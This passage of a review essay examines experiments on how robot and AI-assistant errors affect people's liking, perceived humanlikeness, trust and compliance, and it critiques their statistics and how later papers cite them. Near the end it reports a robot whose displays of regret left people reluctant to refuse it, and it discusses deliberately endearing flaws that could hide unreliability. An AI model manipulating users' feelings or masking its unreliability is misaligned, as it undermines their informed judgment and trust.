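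To see whether errors help, it makes more sense to compare a correct robot with an erring one that has the same manners. The two studies allow twelve such comparisons. Students rated the erring robot significantly lower in nine of them, and there was no significant difference in the other three, all with the strict wheeled robot.

The comparison of polite and strict robots is also flawed, because the two made different errors. The strict arm brought the cubes in an inconvenient order, while the polite arm might bring a red cube to a student who had pressed the black button. Being offered a choice and then overruled is arguably worse than never having had one, so we may not learn much about politeness from the polite arm's low ratings.

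Kumar and colleagues did not measure likability or humanlikeness, so their results don't directly contradict the likability ratings from Bielefeld or Salzburg. Their closest measure to liking was enjoyment, and their enjoyment ratings conflict with those of Ragni and colleagues, whose participants enjoyed the faulty robot more.

Several differences could explain the conflict. The errors got in the way of the students' work, whereas most of the NAO's errors in the Salzburg experiment only interrupted a conversation. The students also used all four versions, so they knew what a working robot was like. At Bielefeld and Salzburg each person met one robot and had nothing to compare it with, which may have made it easier to be charmed by its mistakes. People may also be less forgiving of an arm on a table than of a robot with a head and two legs.

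The effect on the task cannot be the full explanation, because the mismatched gestures at Bielefeld also caused mistakes. But there was only about one mistake per person, and participants may not have noticed each one as it happened, whereas a student who asks for a black cube and gets a red one notices at once. Mirnig and colleagues report that in online surveys about robots in service roles, people also thought less of a robot that had failed, although the drop was smaller when the robot apologised or tried another approach.

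None of these experiments repeats the Bielefeld one. The researchers changed the robot, the task and the type of error at once, so when their results differ, we can't tell which change was responsible. A direct test would need only to compare the robot with matching gestures and the robot with mismatched ones, using larger groups. It would also help to ask participants whether they thought the wrong gestures were deliberate.

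### How later papers describe the 2013 result

Other researchers often describe the 2013 finding as firmer than it is. Mirnig and colleagues wrote that matching gestures made the robot seem more anthropomorphic and more likable, and that mismatched gestures had an even stronger effect. But the difference between matching gestures and no gestures was not significant on either rating in the 2013 study. Mirnig and colleagues also contrasted their own null result on anthropomorphism with that study, writing that its participants had rated the faulty robot as more anthropomorphic than the flawless one, but this difference was not significant either.

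Honig and Oron-Gilad write that Salem and colleagues "found that errors made robots seem more human", but the significant difference in humanlikeness was between a robot that gestured, often wrongly, and one that did not move. They do call the overall evidence on anthropomorphism inconclusive, because a 2015 experiment led by Salem found that errors made a robot seem less human and Mirnig and colleagues found no clear difference. On likability, their review cites the 2017 experiment by Mirnig and colleagues as evidence that failures make robots less likable, and a few paragraphs later as evidence that failures make them more likable, which is what the experiment found.

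The later authors describe the 2013 result in wording close to that of its abstract, so blaming only them would be unfair.

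## Do people trust and follow robots and AI agents that make mistakes?

Researchers who study trust in robots often cite the 2013 experiment, although it did not measure trust. Its humanlikeness scale included the word "trusting", but participants used it to rate how trusting the robot seemed, not how much they trusted it. The closest the experiment came to measuring reliance was finding that participants made more errors when the robot's gestures were mismatched, which indicates reliance only if they were following the robot's arm rather than getting confused.

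In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues later compared this result with research on automation. They noted that most definitions of trust in that field are based on reliability and predictability. Muir and Moray, for instance, argued in 1996 that people trust a machine mainly to the extent that they think it does its job properly. Corritore and colleagues argued in 2003 that a build-up of small errors can damage trust more, and for longer, than one large error. The robot with mismatched gestures appeared to be an exception, because its errors made it less reliable and predictable but seemed to make it more likable and humanlike.

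"To Err is Human(-like)" measured liking and humanlikeness, while the automation researchers were writing about trust, so its result isn't really an exception to theirs. People can like someone without trusting them, as with a forgetful friend they wouldn't rely on for something important.

### A faulty robot in a friend's house

Salem's next experiment did measure trust. Salem ran it at the University of Hertfordshire with Gabriella Lakatos, Farshid Amirabdollahian and Kerstin Dautenhahn, without Eyssel or the rest of the Bielefeld team. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to a house that the university uses for robot research. In the cover story, they were visiting a friend to make lunch, but the friend was out, so the friend's robot greeted them.

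For one group the robot worked correctly. For the other it sometimes drove in the wrong direction and carried out the wrong instruction. It might offer a choice of rock or classical music, for example, and then do something the participant had not chosen, as Westby, Radke and colleagues, in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, describe. The robot then made four unusual requests:

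1. Throw away a pile of unopened letters.
2. Pour orange juice into a plant.
3. Pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe.
4. Log in to the friend's account with a password that the robot supplied.

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reported that a robot's faults significantly lowered people's ratings of its trustworthiness but did not seem to have much influence on whether they did what it asked. Whether they complied did depend significantly on the type of request, such as whether its effects could be undone, so they were not obeying indiscriminately.

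*Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) also reports that people who met the working robot found it more humanlike, helpful, competent and reliable than people who met the faulty one did. Salem's two experiments therefore suggest opposite effects of faults on humanlikeness. The Hertfordshire comparison is cleaner because both groups met a moving robot and the difference lay in its faults, whereas the significant Bielefeld result came from comparing a gesturing robot with a motionless one. The faults also differed in kind, since a robot may look cheeky when it points the wrong way but probably just looks broken when it plays the wrong music.

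It is fair to conclude from the compliance finding that many people obeyed a robot they had just seen fail, but not that its failures made no difference. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues report in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice. If each group had 20 people, a split of 17 to 10 would have been statistically significant, but a split of 16 to 11 would not. The faults could therefore have cut compliance with this request from 80 per cent to 55 per cent without a test detecting it. By the same arithmetic, if the groups did not differ significantly, at least 11 of the 20 people with the faulty robot poured the juice.

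### Does doing what a robot asks mean trusting it?

The researchers asked participants to explain their decisions and sorted the answers into overlapping categories. Twenty-six of the 40 participants indicated that they had followed instructions without questioning them, which the researchers called "autopilot mode". Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were taking part in an experiment, which is probably an undercount because nobody asked participants directly whether being in an experiment had influenced them.

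Salem and colleagues found the autopilot answers alarming and saw a risk of overreliance, which means following or depending on a machine more than its reliability warrants. But participants may instead have trusted the university. Someone could throw away a stranger's letters because an experimenter had obviously arranged the situation, without having any opinion of the robot. Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer, and a few mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority.

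The faults also had little to do with the requests. Participants who saw the robot turn the wrong way in the living room could have thought poorly of its navigation and still reasonably assumed that it was passing on their friend's wishes when it asked them to throw out the letters.

Trust is hard to study in the laboratory. Salem and Dautenhahn (2015), in *Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI*, report a reviewer's objection that trust requires people to have something at stake. But an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment with real danger, and participants may feel safe in any approved university study. Asking participants about their motives doesn't settle the matter either, because, as Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) point out, they typically agree when asked that they complied because they trusted the system.

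In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, a robot led people to a meeting room, then smoke filled the hallway and a fire alarm went off. According to Washburn and colleagues, every participant followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, even after it had made a navigation error on the way in, and only a third noticed the door they had come in through. In later trials, people refused to follow only if the robot had never worked at all or if it pointed them into a dark room blocked by a couch. Several participants said that a lit sign identifying the robot as an emergency guide had made it seem legitimate, so they may have been trusting the sign or whoever put it there.

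Washburn and colleagues got a different result with students who followed a delivery robot round a university library. When the robot stopped at an emergency exit and waited for a minute, nobody opened the door. But the robot only made a sound, and the students didn't know what they were supposed to do, so this is weak evidence about whether they would have refused a clear request. When the robot nudged the door, all three people who saw it thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it. Washburn and colleagues concluded that a fault can put people off if it is noticeable enough. This seems plausible, but three people is a small sample.

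### Serious, early and repeated mistakes

The faults in the Hertfordshire house were fairly minor. In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues varied how much harm a robot's errors would do. They recruited 200 people online and analysed responses from the 154 who passed the attention checks. In an interactive storyboard, participants imagined living with Jace, a fictional humanoid robot that did ten household tasks. For one group, Jace did every task correctly. For the other four groups, it got the first three and last three tasks wrong, with either trivial or severe consequences. One trivial error was picking the wrong puzzle piece. Severe errors included charging a phone in a toaster and bringing a dishwasher tablet instead of paracetamol.

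The story ended with a fire in the kitchen. Participants could leave it to Jace, deal with it themselves, put it out with Jace, or leave the house with Jace and call the fire brigade. Their choices differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.001). People whose robot had made no errors were more likely than expected to leave the fire to Jace. People who had seen severe errors at both the beginning and the end were more likely to say they did not trust Jace and would handle the fire alone, and less likely to choose to put it out with Jace.

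So errors changed people's choices in an imagined emergency, but did not clearly change people's behaviour in a real room at Hertfordshire. One possible reason is that an error involving a toaster about to catch fire gives people a much stronger reason to distrust a robot than playing the wrong music does. Another is that choosing an option on a screen is more like answering a questionnaire than taking an action, and the faults at Hertfordshire also changed questionnaire answers.

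Rossi and colleagues also concluded that severe errors do more damage early in a relationship. The storyboard gives this little support. One group saw severe errors first and trivial ones last, another saw the reverse, and neither group's choices stood out significantly in the published breakdown. The conclusion seems to depend on a second study, in which six people visited a physical robot twice a week for three weeks. The robot made its severe errors, such as revealing a participant's personal information to a visitor, on the first day for three of them and on the last day for the other three. With groups this small, even if everyone in one group trusted the robot and nobody in the other did, the p-value would still be 0.10. Early errors may well be worse, since a new acquaintance has no good record to set against them, but a study of six people is too small to establish this.

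The evidence that repetition matters comes from a larger sample. Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’* describes a University of Michigan experiment in which 240 people each worked with a robot that made mistakes and then offered apologies, explanations, denials or promises to make up for them. After three mistakes people had lost trust in the robot, and none of these strategies restored it. The Bielefeld robot made eleven wrong gestures in five minutes. If participants had counted each one as a failure of this kind, they would probably have stopped trusting the robot well before the ninth item, however much they liked it.

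### An AI assistant that gives false clues

Westby and colleagues tested whether errors have similar effects when the machine has no body. They put 69 people, mostly young adults from a university setting, into 20 teams that worked on a difficult puzzle over a video call. The experimenters introduced an "AI assistant" called the Puzzle Master, which was only a voice and a black screen. It gave each team six clues over 40 minutes, which were true for half of the teams and false for the rest. For example, it told teams in the false-clue condition that a rule depended on the sizes of some gems when it depended on the distance between them. In each condition, half of the teams heard a voice actor and half heard a computer-generated voice.

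The table shows how false clues changed each rating compared with true ones. The figures are points per question on a five-point scale, calculated from the published regression results. Animacy means seeming to act of one's own accord.

| Rating | Computer-generated voice | Human voice |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Animacy | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| Intelligence | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Trustworthiness | −2.6 | −2.1 |

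False clues made the assistant seem less human when it sounded like a computer and slightly more human when it sounded like a person. Westby and colleagues suggest that people expected an assistant with a human voice to struggle with the puzzle as they did, and one with a computer voice to know the answers. They designed the experiment partly to explain why earlier studies of faulty robots had conflicting results on humanlikeness, and differences in voice could be part of the explanation.

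The evidence for an increase with the human voice is weak, though. The difference between the two voices is significant, but the published standard errors imply that neither of the small increases in the right-hand column would be significant on its own. The result also fits poorly with the 2013 finding, because the Bielefeld robot had a synthetic voice, and with a synthetic voice the false clues made the assistant seem less human. But that robot's spoken instructions were correct and only its gestures were wrong, so the two cases may not be comparable.

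False clues greatly reduced trust in the assistant, and the size of the drop did not depend significantly on whether its voice was human. Part of the drop was almost guaranteed, because the trust questionnaire included statements such as "The Puzzle Master gave helpful clues", which people who had just followed false clues for 40 minutes would disagree with. Still, participants clearly noticed that the advice was bad.

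The effect on reliance is less clear. After 30 minutes, teams with true clues had passed 1.4 more of the puzzle's seven milestones than teams with false clues. At 40 minutes the gap was 1.2 and no longer statistically significant. Westby and colleagues suggest that teams learned to ignore the bad advice, and they saw several teams with false clues speed up towards the end. But the average gap hardly shrank, and with only 20 teams, a difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

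The Puzzle Master was also a very limited AI agent. It played recorded clues at fixed times, could not answer questions and took no actions. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people judge bad advice from something they believe to be an AI. It did not test agents that carry out tasks, such as booking a flight or editing a file, whose mistakes would be actions rather than advice.

### Which parts of the robot result might carry over?

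At Bielefeld, the robot's gestures contradicted its correct spoken instructions, so anyone paying attention had both a warning and the right answer. A chatbot may state a false claim as fluently as a true one, with nothing to contradict it, so people would probably catch fewer of these mistakes.

If people don't notice an AI agent's mistakes, the likability result probably doesn't extend to those mistakes. The proposed reasons for liking an erring robot, such as thinking it is teasing or finding it less machine-like, all require the person to notice something odd. The result is more likely to hold for obvious slips that do little harm, such as a voice assistant mispronouncing a name. When an agent acts for a user, the user may discover its mistake only on arriving at the wrong airport. Such a mistake is more like the robot arm fetching the wrong cube in the 2026 study by Kumar and colleagues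 than the chatty robot's errors in the study by Mirnig and colleagues.

Hidden errors are also a problem for trust. Westby and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people made guesses with the help of a machine learning model. People trusted the model less when they saw that its accuracy was low, even if its advertised accuracy was high. But people can only adjust their trust this way if they find out which answers were wrong. Salem and colleagues note that a driver may never discover that a satellite navigation system chose a poor route. They also give the more worrying example of a malfunctioning home robot that reminds someone with dementia to take the same dose of medicine several times.

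### Should designers make robots imperfect on purpose?

The Bielefeld team suggested in 2013 that the appeal of imperfection might change how people design social robots, but noted that some tasks require a robot to be reliable. Allen (2015), in *Research reveals robot flaws are key to interacting with humans*, reported a stronger claim from work at the University of Lincoln, that people are less likely to form a successful working relationship with a robot that is too perfect. The Lincoln robots are companions for people such as children with autism. This is probably the best case for designed imperfection, because a companion can't do much good if nobody likes spending time with it.

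Mirnig and colleagues had a more modest aim. They argued that social robots still make errors anyway, so researchers should learn from the faulty interactions instead of discarding them, which does not require adding any faults.

The main objection is that a likable manner could hide how unreliable a machine is. Some experiments suggest that features unrelated to reliability can make people react less strongly to errors. *Blind Trust* describes a comparison between a voice-operated calculator kiosk and a humanoid version. People trusted the humanoid version more, and errors reduced their trust in it less, although a humanoid body does not make a calculator more accurate. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* covers an experiment with a humanoid assistant that dropped an egg and displayed regret. Many participants were then reluctant to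 say no to it, apparently because they expected to upset it again. One complained of emotional blackmail, and another lied to the robot.

Neither experiment used deliberate mistakes to win people over, so they support the objection only indirectly. The Hertfordshire results count against part of it, because people there rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy and its faults evidently did not hide anything. The problem was that many of them still did what it asked.

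Much depends on whether the imperfection is informative. If a robot hesitates when its sensors give an uncertain reading, the hesitation gives the user accurate information, and the user may like the robot better for it. If a robot points to the wrong cupboard because its designers wanted it to seem endearing, the user is misled, and at Bielefeld participants misplaced about one item each as a result. Designers could instead put the clumsiness somewhere harmless, such as the greeting, but people who had got used to small blunders might then take longer to recognise a real fault.
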